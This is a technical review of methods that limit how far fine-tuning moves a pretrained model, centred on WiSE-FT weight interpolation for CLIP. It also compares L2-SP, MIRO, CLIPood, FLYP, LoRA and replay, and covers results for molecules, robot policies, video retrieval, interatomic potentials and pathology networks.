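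### Averaging two heads

The method is easiest to follow when fine-tuning changes only the head. The zero-shot head $W_0$ and the fine-tuned head $W_1$ then receive the same features $g(x)$, and

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha W_1\big]=(1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0+\alpha\,g(x)^\top W_1.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two models' class scores, so for a linear head, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the predictions.

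Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classes are lemon and fig, the source data is photographs, and the input is a sketch of a lemon. The zero-shot model scores lemon well above fig, at 2.0 to 0.5. The fine-tuned model scores fig slightly above lemon, at 1.1 to 0.9. At $\alpha=0.5$ the averages are 1.45 for lemon and 0.80 for fig, so the combined model answers lemon. It would do so at any $\alpha$ below 0.88, because the zero-shot model's lead of 1.5 for lemon is much larger than the fine-tuned model's lead of 0.2 for fig.

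For an in-domain photograph of a lemon, the zero-shot model gives lemon a score of 1.0 and fig 1.2, while the fine-tuned model gives them 3.0 and 0.4. The averages are 2.0 and 0.8, so the combined model is again right, this time because the fine-tuned model's margin for lemon is larger than the zero-shot model's margin for fig.

Both examples assume that each model is more confident where it is more often right. Wortsman and colleagues checked this on CLIP by measuring the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores. The zero-shot model had the larger gap on the shifted test sets, and the fine-tuned head had the larger gap on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the average's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often than the fine-tuned one's on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, which is the most like ImageNet. A zero-shot model that was confidently wrong in the target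 domain would lower the average's accuracy there.

Averaging two models' scores can work even when the models share no weights. Wortsman and colleagues also averaged the scores of zero-shot CLIP with those of an EfficientNet, a separately trained convolutional network. Compared with the EfficientNet alone, the combination raised mean accuracy over five shifted versions of ImageNet from 62.3% to 75.9% and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 86.5% to 86.2%. It has to run both networks on every image, whereas WiSE-FT runs only one.

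### Results for CLIP

The main experiments fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14@336 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, $\alpha=0.5$ | Head only | Head only, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 89.6 |
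| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 | 58.7 | 63.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.9 |

Interpolating the fully fine-tuned model raised its mean accuracy under shift by 8.3 points and its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6. A 0.6-point gain on ImageNet would normally come with a far smaller gain under shift, so nearly all of the 8.3 points is effective robustness. The interpolated model also beat the zero-shot model on all five shifted sets, though only by 0.4 points on ImageNet-R. Interpolating the head alone also recovered robustness, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points.

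Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, repeated the test on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. Its mean accuracy under shift was 48.7% zero-shot, 44.2% after full fine-tuning and 52.4% at $\alpha=0.5$.

Wortsman and colleagues then tested six shifts from other sources. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are new collections of images in the style of CIFAR-10, and the last two rows contain results on sets of video frames. The FMoW row shows accuracy in the worst region, and the iWildCam row shows macro F1.

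| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | $\alpha=0.5$ | Gain over fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 3.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 23.2 |

The two largest gains, on the video sets, are the least impressive. There the team had trained only the head, which greatly reduced performance, and the interpolated model was still no better than the zero-shot model. The gain on iWildCam is more surprising, because the zero-shot model scores only 15.5 and is nearly useless for identifying animals in camera-trap photos, yet mixing it in at half weight raised the fine-tuned model's score from 39.9 to 46.1.

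### Sensitivity to the learning rate

Interpolation also makes the choice of training settings matter less. When CLIP ViT-B/16 was fine-tuned for ten epochs at two learning rates a factor of ten apart, ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by up to 8 points. Comparing the two runs on source data would not have revealed that one was much more robust. Over a wider range of learning rates, the settings that were better on ImageNet were worse under shift.

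When Wortsman and colleagues took the run with the high learning rate and varied $\alpha$, the resulting models were as good as or better than anything they got by changing the learning rate, the number of epochs or the other settings they tried. Only one kind of alternative kept up, which was also a form of weight averaging. It maintains a running average $\mu$ during training, starting from $\mu=\theta_0$ and updating it after each step $t$ by

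$$\mu \leftarrow \beta\mu+(1-\beta)\theta_t .$$

After $T$ steps, the starting weights make up a fraction $\beta^T$ of the average. The result is WiSE-FT with $\alpha=1-\beta^T$, using an average of the weights from training instead of the final weights. With $\beta=0.9999$ and 10,000 steps, $\beta^T$ is 0.37 and $\alpha$ is 0.63.

This may help explain why MPA, which also averages weights, did so much better than ERM in Teterwak's CLIP experiments. An average over a training run includes weights from early on, when the model was still close to its pretrained weights.

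### Why averaging every layer can work

The algebra for a linear head does not carry over to a whole network, because the network's output is not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks generally fails badly. For example, in a network that computes $y=v\,b\,x$, the weights $(v,b)=(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give $y=x$, but their average, $(0,0)$, always gives zero. Earlier experiments on large networks similarly found that averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random initial weights produces a network no more accurate than guessing.

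Fine-tuning differs because $\theta_1$ starts out at $\theta_0$ and usually stays fairly near it. Suppose it moves $(1,1)$ to $(1.2,1.1)$, so that the output changes from $x$ to $1.32x$. The halfway weights $(1.1,1.05)$ output $1.155x$, almost exactly the $1.16x$ that comes from averaging the two outputs. Wortsman and colleagues prove the general version. If the output changes linearly along the straight line between the two sets of weights, so that $f(\theta)=f(\theta_0)+\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$, then

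$$f\big((1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1\big)=f(\theta_0)+\alpha\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top(\theta_1-\theta_0)=(1-\alpha)f(\theta_0)+\alpha f(\theta_1).$$

In that case, the lemon examples apply to the whole network. For CLIP this holds only roughly, since averaging the weights and averaging the outputs gave somewhat different results, though both improved robustness.

On ImageNet and on each of the five shifted sets, the interpolated model was at least as accurate at every $\alpha$ as the weighted average of the pretrained and fine-tuned models' accuracies. At $\alpha=0.5$, it reached 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% under shift, compared with weighted averages of 81.4% and 71.0%. On each of the six test sets, some value of $\alpha$ also gave higher accuracy than both the pretrained and fine-tuned models.

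The explanation for this is less settled. Earlier work found that error stays low along the line between the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, and conjectured that points along this line lie nearer the center of a low-error region. Wortsman and colleagues consider it an open question what shape this region has and why low error on the source data should go with low error on shifted data. Complementary mistakes are a good candidate for explaining why the two go together, but the team measured them only for models that share a backbone and differ in their heads.

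Xiao and colleagues found a case where the method hardly works. They fine-tuned CLIP while training it to reproduce the pretrained model's features on altered images. The resulting model was slightly more accurate than WiSE-FT, with 77.5% on ImageNet and 53.1% under shift. Interpolating it toward the zero-shot model improved accuracy under shift only for $\alpha$ close to 1, and ImageNet accuracy fell. They suspect that their training had moved the weights out of the shared low-error region. The fine-tuned model may also have already kept most of what interpolation would have restored, so that it and the zero-shot model no longer made very different mistakes. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

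### Choosing α without target labels

The best $\alpha$ depends on the target domain, but domain generalization allows no target data for choosing it. Without a better way to choose, Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5. This is a good default for CLIP, where its accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of the best $\alpha$, on average over the five shifts.

Interpolation does less well on three other pretrained models that Wortsman's group tried. ALIGN and BASIC-L are image-text models similar to CLIP, and the third is a vision transformer trained on JFT-300M's labels. Each cell of the table gives ImageNet accuracy, then mean accuracy over the five shifts. The last column uses the smallest $\alpha$ at which source accuracy is at least as high as with full fine-tuning. This rule needs no target labels, and Wortsman's group did not test it.

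| Model | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | $\alpha=0.5$ | Smallest $\alpha$ that keeps source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | 76.6, 73.4 | 86.2, 68.6 | 86.8, 76.9 | 0.40: 86.2, 77.3 |
| ALIGN | 76.4, 74.6 | 88.2, 75.0 | 86.3, 78.4 | 0.85: 88.2, 76.7 |
| ViT-H/14, JFT labels | 72.9, 65.3 | 85.4, 69.8 | 82.9, 72.1 | 0.90: 85.4, 71.2 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6, 84.1 | 87.5, 76.3 | 87.9, 83.4 | 0.20: 87.5, 85.0 |

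At $\alpha=0.5$, ALIGN loses 1.9 points on ImageNet and the JFT model loses 2.5. BASIC-L keeps its ImageNet accuracy but is less accurate under shift than before fine-tuning. The rule in the last column avoids both problems in these four cases, but for ALIGN and the JFT model its accuracy under shift is 1 to 2 points lower than at $\alpha=0.5$. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the same ImageNet images are used to choose $\alpha$ and to report accuracy.

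Choosing the $\alpha$ with the highest source accuracy would be worse. For BASIC-L, values of 0.5 and 0.8 tie at 87.9% on ImageNet, but their accuracies under shift are 83.4% and 80.4%, both below the zero-shot model's. Source accuracy is nearly flat over much of the range of $\alpha$, so it is little help in choosing a value within that range.

The best value of $\alpha$ also depends on the number of labeled examples. With one example per class, small values worked best, and the zero-shot model beat a fine-tuned head on average over seven datasets. With more examples, the best value rose.

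### Pretrained models that cannot yet do the task

WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that already makes predictions for the task, because $\theta_0$ has to include a head. CLIP builds one from captions. For the JFT model, Wortsman's group had to build one by hand. They matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to classes among JFT's 18,000 and copied the corresponding weights from the model's final layer. One could instead interpolate toward a model whose head came from linear probing.

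Another way around the problem is to interpolate only the backbone and keep the fine-tuned head. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) did this in *RoFt-Mol*, a comparison of eight fine-tuning methods for networks that predict the properties of molecules. They used six pretrained networks and 12 datasets, eight for classification (such as whether a compound is toxic) and four for regression (such as how well it dissolves). Some tests used molecules whose core structure did not occur in the training data, or molecules of a different size.

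When pretraining used no labels, WiSE-FT did well on classification but poorly on regression, where penalizing changes to the weights worked better. The classification gains were small when plenty of labels were available. For one network pretrained without labels and tested on molecules with unfamiliar core structures, WiSE-FT averaged 73.6 over the eight datasets and full fine-tuning averaged 73.8. (The score is the chance, in percent, that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) WiSE-FT had a slightly better average rank because it won on more of the datasets. The same comparison led to DWiSE-FT, which combines interpolation with ideas from the weight penalty and did well on both classification and regression.

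Liu and colleagues attribute the weak regression results to the need for precise numbers. The two-layer example from Kumar's distortion theory illustrates how interpolation could lose that precision. In the example, full fine-tuning raised the first backbone weight from 0.707 to 1.132 and fitted a head of 0.884 to it. Moving the backbone halfway back to its pretrained weights, while keeping the fine-tuned head, lowers the first weight to 0.92. The prediction at the training point then falls from 1 to 0.81, while the prediction at the target point stays at 0.625. A classifier's prediction can often stay the same after such a change, because the highest score may still be the highest, but in regression the change is a 19% error.

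### Robot policies

A pretrained robot policy already outputs movements, so it doesn't need a new output head. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such policies on 50 to 100 demonstrations of a new task, such as wiping a whiteboard or putting dishes in a drying rack, all recorded in one place. They then tested the robot with other objects, backgrounds and camera angles. In simulation, policies that were fine-tuned for longer lost their older skills and eventually became less successful even at the task they were learning.

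Interpolating the fine-tuned policy's weights with those of the original policy, a procedure called RETAIN, matched the fine-tuned policy in the original setting and did much better in new ones. On the real robots, its success rate in unfamiliar scenes was about 40% higher on average than the best earlier fine-tuning method's. The benefit grew with the amount of pretraining data. That fits Hwang's finding that CLIP models with the largest pretraining sets lost the most in aggressive fine-tuning, since those models would have the most to recover.

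Yadav and colleagues also used a separate $\alpha$ for the vision, language and action parts of the network. Interpolating only the language part was often enough. They chose $\alpha$ by trying the robot in one changed scene and then tested it in others. This requires less than a full target dataset, but more target data than domain generalization strictly allows.

The procedure can add several skills in a row. After each task, the merged policy becomes the starting point for the next round of fine-tuning. If round $n$ changes the weights by $\Delta_n$, merging keeps $\alpha\Delta_n$, and after $N$ rounds the policy has weights

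$$\theta_0+\alpha(\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_N).$$

So the first skill keeps the same weight in the sum as the last one, although later updates can still interfere with it.

Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, used interpolation to control a change of style. They froze a policy with seven billion weights and trained an addition of 8 to 384 parameters with a reward for carrying objects higher. Multiplying the learned addition by $\alpha$ interpolates between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, because $W+\alpha\Delta W=(1-\alpha)W+\alpha(W+\Delta W)$.

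Adding 256 numbers raised the carrying height by 65 mm, but the policy's success rate on eight tasks outside the training fell from 96% to 54%. At $\alpha=0.6$ the success rate was back at 93%, and the robot still carried objects 32 mm higher. The first half of the style change therefore lowered the success rate by only 3 points, while the second half lowered it by another 39. These tasks used the same objects and scene as the training tasks, so the result is more about keeping old skills than about handling new domains.

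Interpolation also allowed a fairer comparison of training methods. At full strength, an evolutionary search that tries random variations of the addition produced about twice as much style change as reinforcement learning (5.8 against 2.9 on the researchers' scale), but its success rate on the other tasks was 24%. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled both additions down until success on those tasks reached 90%, reinforcement learning still produced a style change of 1.65, compared with 0.45 for the search.

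### Retrieval with vision-language models

The original WiSE-FT experiments covered only image classification, with language left to later work. None of the newer experiments described in this section tests whether interpolation restores safety behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests, that a chat model loses during fine-tuning. This seems a natural use for interpolation, since the original chat model has the behavior, but recovered accuracy on images is not evidence that it would work.

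In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned six CLIP-style models and tested them throughout training. In one test, the models matched pictures with descriptions that left out the class name, such as "a bird with" followed by a list of features. In 65 of 72 cases on datasets with different classes from the training data, this ability peaked before the checkpoint that was best at naming the training classes, then typically fell by one to two points.

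In one of these settings, where a model was trained on 200 bird species, interpolation recovered part of the lost ability on other species while keeping performance on the training species high. The team did not interpolate the models with new components for handling names and features separately, because those components had no pretrained counterparts to average with.

Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) ran a test closer to language models in *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*. They adapted an embedding model that finds videos matching a text query and is built on an eight-billion-parameter multimodal language model. The original model is good at queries about what a scene contains and poor at queries that depend on the order of events. It can barely distinguish a clip of a hand pushing a cup from the same clip played backward.

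Ordinary fine-tuning on time-sensitive data improved the second ability and damaged the first. Oyama and colleagues compared two remedies, interpolating the fine-tuned model at $\alpha=0.5$ and training with two extra loss terms. The "keep loss" penalizes outputs that drift from the original model's, and the "pair loss" pushes each clip away from its reversed copy. In the table, the first two columns give the percentage of queries for which the right video ranked first, and the last two give scores for retrieving actions that have an opposite, on two datasets absent from training.

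| Model | General queries | Reversed copies among the candidates | Opposite actions, Charades | Opposite actions, EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 55.5 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.7 | 57.8 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| Interpolated, $\alpha=0.5$ | 58.9 | 61.0 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
| Trained with both extra losses | 58.4 | 63.2 | 72.4 | 75.3 |

Interpolation again beat both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model on general queries and reversed copies. The researchers' method, training with the extra losses, beat interpolation on the three time-sensitive tests and was half a point behind on general queries. They also compared the two methods over the whole range of $\alpha$. At equal scores on general queries, their method was 2 to 4 points ahead on the time-sensitive tests.

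The keep loss probably does not explain that lead, since the interpolated model had trained without either the keep loss or the pair loss. When the researchers trained a model with only the pair loss and then interpolated its weights with the pretrained ones, it came within a point of their full method on the tests in the table. Interpolating after training therefore worked about as well as using the keep loss during training, and the lead came from the pair loss.

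The keep loss needs only one training run and no choice of $\alpha$, but its strength must be chosen. The researchers had no separate validation set, so they chose both $\alpha$ and the keep loss's strength on test data. Choosing the strength on held-out training clips gave the same value.

Across 28 variants, including interpolated ones, scores on general queries correlated more strongly with how close a model's outputs stayed to the original's (0.92) than with how far its weights had moved. If this holds more widely, interpolation preserves old abilities by bringing the outputs closer to the original's, and the distance between the weights matters only indirectly.

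## Other limits on how far fine-tuning moves the model

WiSE-FT moves a model back toward its pretrained weights after fine-tuning. Other methods limit the change during fine-tuning. Some keep the weights, features or outputs close to the pretrained model's. Others keep the pretraining loss, train only part of the network, or mix in data similar to the pretraining data.

### Penalizing changes to the weights

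Training usually includes weight decay, a small penalty that pulls the weights toward zero. In fine-tuning, this also pulls them away from their pretrained values. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed penalizing the distance from the pretrained values instead. Their method, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), adds this term to the loss:

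$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|B-B_0\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\|v\|^2.$$

$B$ and $B_0$ are the current and pretrained backbone weights, $v$ is the head, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each part. The head has no pretrained values, so it gets ordinary weight decay.

The effect is easiest to see if the source loss is quadratic, like a bowl with its lowest point at $w^*$. The bowl is steeper in some directions than in others. Let $h_i$ be its curvature along direction $i$ (an eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives). Along that direction, the penalized loss is $\frac{h_i}{2}(w_i-w_i^*)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_i-w_i^0)^2$, where $w_i^0$ is the pretrained value. Setting the derivative to zero gives

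$$w_i=\frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}\,w_i^*+\frac{\lambda}{h_i+\lambda}\,w_i^0.$$

The two fractions add up to 1, so the solution lies between the pretrained value and $w_i^*$, the value that best fits the source data. With $\lambda=1$, the weight moves 90% of the way to $w_i^*$ in a direction with curvature 9, but only 9% of the way in a direction with curvature 0.1. WiSE-FT with a mixing coefficient of 0.5 moves the weights halfway in every direction.

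L2-SP can also undo feature distortion in the two-layer example. If the penalty applies to the backbone alone, the total loss is zero only when the backbone has its pretrained weights and the head is $\sqrt2$, and this model is correct for every input. But fine-tuning fits the source data quickly, and a weak penalty then pulls the backbone back slowly, so a short run would end before the distortion is undone.

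Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet to recognize 120 breeds of dog. Accuracy was 81.4% with weight decay and 85.1% with L2-SP. When they put the original ImageNet head back, the network had lost 14.1 points of ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning with weight decay and 4.7 after L2-SP. These results measure how well the network learned the new task and remembered the old one, not its OOD accuracy.

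Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Finetune like you pretrain*, using a CLIP ViT-B/16 to compare L2-SP with LP-FT and with their own method, FLYP, which keeps CLIP's original loss. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet and its five usual shifted versions, and macro F1 on iWildCam's new cameras. For the "+ WiSE-FT" columns, they interpolated each model with the zero-shot model, using the mixing coefficient that scored best on held-out source data.

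| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet + WiSE-FT | Five shifts | Five shifts + WiSE-FT | iWildCam | iWildCam + WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 | 82.5 | 54.8 | 61.3 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 82.2 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 82.1 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 34.7 | 35.7 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 82.9 | 60.2 | 63.2 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

L2-SP beat full fine-tuning by 3.1 points on the shifted sets before interpolation but trailed it by 2.4 points afterward. L2-SP probably leaves the fine-tuned model too similar to the zero-shot model for interpolation to add much.

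Interpolation did not change the iWildCam scores for full fine-tuning and L2-SP, presumably because the fine-tuned model itself had the best source score. Wortsman et al. gained 6.2 points on iWildCam with a fixed coefficient of 0.5, so choosing the coefficient on source data may have understated the benefit of interpolation.

### Keeping the features informative

Two networks with different weights can compute the same features, so a limit on the weights controls the features only indirectly. *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced MIRO, which constrains the features directly. MIRO aims for features that carry as much information as possible about those of an "oracle", a hypothetical model that works in every domain. Since no such oracle is available, MIRO uses the pretrained model in its place.

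Let $z_j$ be feature $j$ of an image in the model during fine-tuning, and $z_j^0$ the same feature in the pretrained model. MIRO adds to the source loss

$$\lambda\sum_j\left(\log\sigma_j^2+\frac{(z_j^0-z_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}\right),$$

averaged over images, where training also learns the variances $\sigma_j^2$. If the average squared change in a feature is $d_j$, the best variance is $\sigma_j^2=d_j$, and the feature's penalty becomes $\lambda(\log d_j+1)$. Raising $d_j$ from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore costs as much as raising it from 1 to 2. A few features can change a lot at moderate cost while the others stay almost fixed. In practice, the learned variances were small in the early layers and larger near the output, so the early layers changed least.

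The derivation gives a lower bound on the information about the oracle, and the bound gets looser the further the pretrained model is from the oracle. The experiments are consistent with this. With CLIP or with SWAG, a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, a stronger penalty increased MIRO's advantage over ERM. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a stronger penalty reduced the advantage, most clearly when the hidden domain was cartoons or sketches, which ImageNet barely contains.

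MIRO's gain over ERM on DomainBed was 1.7 points with that ResNet-50, 6.1 with SWAG and 12.6 with a CLIP vision transformer. On the ResNet-50, L2-SP and LP-FT were both slightly worse than ERM. The CLIP gain is measured against a weak ERM baseline of 61.1%. In *CLIPood*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built the starting head from captions, used a small learning rate, and got 76.7% from ERM with a CLIP ViT-B/16, three points above MIRO's reported 73.7%. Most of MIRO's gain on CLIP may therefore come from preventing damage that more careful ERM also avoids.

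Cha and colleagues combined MIRO with SWAD, which averages weights along the training run, but did not report combining MIRO with WiSE-FT. SWAD reduced MIRO's gain over ERM from 1.7 to 1.2 points on the ResNet-50 and from 6.1 to 4.1 on SWAG.

Xiao and colleagues used a simpler penalty, the squared difference between the current and pretrained features. On a CLIP ViT-B/32, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9% and mean accuracy on the five shifted sets from 44.2% to 51.3%. They then computed the penalty on images whose main object was covered with patches from another photograph. If all the training photographs of a butterfly show it on flowers, a fine-tuned model may answer "butterfly" when only the flowers are visible, and matching the pretrained features discourages this. The altered images raised mean accuracy on the shifted sets to 53.1%, so the plain penalty produced about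 four fifths of the total gain. Adding WiSE-FT to this method gave almost no further improvement.

### Tying the outputs to the text encoder

CLIPood classifies images by comparing them with captions, as the zero-shot model does, and freezes the text encoder. Its loss also uses the distances between captions. Let $s_c$ be the similarity between the image and the caption of class $c$, and let $d_{yc}$ be 1 minus the similarity between the captions of the correct class $y$ and class $c$. The loss is

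$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{(s_c+0.3\,d_{yc})/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.01.$$

In an invented example, a cat photograph has a similarity of 0.25 with the caption "cat", 0.24 with "dog" and 0.20 with "truck". The dog caption is 0.1 away from the cat caption, and the truck caption is 0.3 away. The extra term raises the similarity with "dog" to 0.27 and with "truck" to 0.29. The loss rises from 0.32 to 4.1, mostly because of the truck caption. Training therefore separates the photograph most strongly from captions with unrelated meanings, which preserves the relations between classes that CLIP learned in pretraining.

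CLIPood also averages the model's weights over the training run. The first and last tenths of the run each contribute about 20% of the average, twice as much as in a plain average, which makes the result similar to WiSE-FT's.

Shu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 images per ImageNet class. Full fine-tuning scored 68.2% on ImageNet and averaged 57.6% on four shifted versions of it. Their method, CLIPood, scored 71.6% and 60.4%. Replacing CLIPood's weight averaging with WiSE-FT lowered accuracy on DomainNet from 63.5% to 62.7%. They did not report results for ordinary fine-tuning with WiSE-FT, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from CLIPood's loss.

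On TerraIncognita, where zero-shot CLIP does badly, CLIPood did no better than this better-tuned ERM (60.4% against 60.9%). Shu and colleagues expect small gains when zero-shot accuracy is very low, because there is little useful knowledge to preserve.

### Keeping the original loss

FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a fig", and continues CLIP's contrastive training on the image-caption pairs. It updates both encoders, whereas standard fine-tuning updates the image encoder and a head.

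Changing the contrastive loss lowered scores on two labeled datasets, even though the loss seems badly suited to labeled data. It treats every other caption in the batch as a wrong answer, including copies of the right one. In PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of tissue patches, about half of a balanced batch of 256 has the same caption as any given image. When Goyal and colleagues removed these copies from the loss, accuracy fell by 1.3 points. On iWildCam, replacing the contrastive loss with an ordinary classification loss lowered the ID score by 2 points and the OOD score by 0.6. Freezing the text encoder lowered them by 2.5 and 1.3.

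The paper concludes that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly. Its experiments show that the loss and the text encoder both matter, but not that they matter because they match pretraining.

FLYP beat full fine-tuning by 5.4 points on the five shifted sets without WiSE-FT and by 1.9 points with it. On iWildCam, its advantage without WiSE-FT was 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

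CLIPood freezes the text encoder, while FLYP does better by training it. Differences in their tests may explain this. Shu and colleagues also wanted CLIPood to recognize classes absent from training, and they argue that training the text encoder on a handful of class captions would distort its knowledge of other concepts. FLYP's tests under shift used the same classes as training, so they would not have revealed such damage.

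### Training only part of the network

Another option is to freeze some of the weights. Li and colleagues froze the first layers of their ResNet-101 and found that this could improve ordinary fine-tuning considerably. But L2-SP with no frozen layers did better than ordinary fine-tuning, no matter how many layers were frozen. In transformers, one can also train only the attention layers, which combine information from different patches or words and hold about a third of the weights in a standard block.

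LoRA freezes every pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $UA$, so the layer computes $(W+UA)x$. $U$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is a small number called the rank. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. $U$ starts at zero, so training begins at the pretrained model. LoRA restricts the form of the correction but not its size, so the features can still move a long way as the entries of $U$ and $A$ grow.

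Training too little of the network can also hurt. Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods on molecules and found that partial fine-tuning tended to underfit with few labeled examples, particularly when the model had to predict a number. Penalizing changes to the features worked well after supervised pretraining, which had already taught the network about molecular properties.

### Replaying pretraining-like data

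*Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways to fine-tune networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom: full fine-tuning, two kinds of freezing, LoRA, two kinds of replay, and replay combined with LoRA. Most comparisons started from a network pretrained on inorganic crystals. The new tasks were lithium electrolytes, ice, salt water, a chemical reaction and biomolecules.

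With replay, each training step uses a batch from the new task and a batch of replay examples. Both batches go through the same backbone but have separate heads, and the total loss is the sum of their losses. The replay examples can come from the pretraining data or be any varied set of structures labeled by the pretrained model. The two kinds of replay performed almost equally well, so replay does not require access to the original training data.

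The biomolecules differ most from the crystals. Full fine-tuning gave the most accurate predictions for them, but its errors on the original crystals grew by orders of magnitude. LoRA caused somewhat less forgetting. Only replay consistently kept accuracy on the original distribution close to the pretrained model's, but it was somewhat less accurate than full fine-tuning on the biomolecules.

Tompa and colleagues also searched for atomic arrangements where a model wrongly predicts attraction between atoms that are too close together. Full fine-tuning and LoRA created many such errors, and without replay the number rose as the fine-tuning set grew. Models fine-tuned with replay had few or none. These errors did not destabilize the simulations at moderate temperatures, so they matter mainly for searches that explore unusual structures.

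The lithium experiment tested generalization to a new domain, which is different from keeping accuracy on old data. The team fine-tuned on 500 configurations of one electrolyte and tested on other electrolytes. All the methods improved on the pretrained model for more than 130 closely related compounds, and replay did best on more distant ones.

Replay took 3 to 15 times as much computation as full fine-tuning. Adding LoRA to replay tended to make the new task harder to learn. A better pretrained model made more difference than the choice among most fine-tuning methods. The seven strategies did not include interpolation, which might have preserved some of the original accuracy with much less computation.

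### Pathology models that improved by moving

Fine-tuning can also raise robustness. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) studies ten networks pretrained on images of tissue slides. The features of such networks depend partly on the scanner and the stain, so the same tissue can produce different features if two laboratories prepare it.

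One of the networks, Phikon-v2, shows the problem clearly. The team gave it tumor and normal lymph-node images from five Dutch medical centers and clustered the resulting features without using the labels. They compared the clusters with the true groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Clusters compared with | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
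|---|---|---|
| Medical center | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Tumor or normal | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Before fine-tuning, images from the three centers that used the same scanner formed a single cluster, and images from the other two centers each formed their own. Afterward, images from all five centers were mixed together, and the tumor images had separated from the normal ones. None of the five centers had supplied data for the fine-tuning, so the change carried over to unseen hospitals.

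All ten networks improved on a robustness index, which measures whether images lie close together in feature space because of their biology or because of their medical center. The average rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Phikon, an older network, still scored only 0.24 on the lymph-node images, up from 0.01.

Accuracy on other tasks also mostly rose. The average score over 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumors and predicting mutations, rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten networks improved. On 16 image datasets, eight of the ten improved in overall ranking, one stayed level and one got slightly worse.

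Fine-tuning changed more than the networks' final layers. Filiot and colleagues tested how well another network, H-Optimus-0, could find the same piece of tissue in images from different scanners. After fine-tuning, it reached the original network's performance about eight layers earlier than the original did. Freezing the early layers would probably have blocked part of this change, and a penalty keeping Phikon-v2's features close to their pretrained values would have preserved the grouping by medical center.

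Unlike full fine-tuning on source labels, this method used no labels and aimed directly at removing the effect of scanners and stains, though the main text does not describe the training procedure. The study contradicts the idea that moving away from the pretrained state is itself harmful, but not the evidence that full fine-tuning with ordinary labels often harms CLIP.

The evidence for better accuracy in new hospitals is also indirect. The robustness index measures distances between features, and a linear head can ignore a large difference between hospitals if another direction separates the classes. Phikon-v2's average linear-probe score rose only from 79.3 to 80.7, much less than the change in its clusters might suggest.

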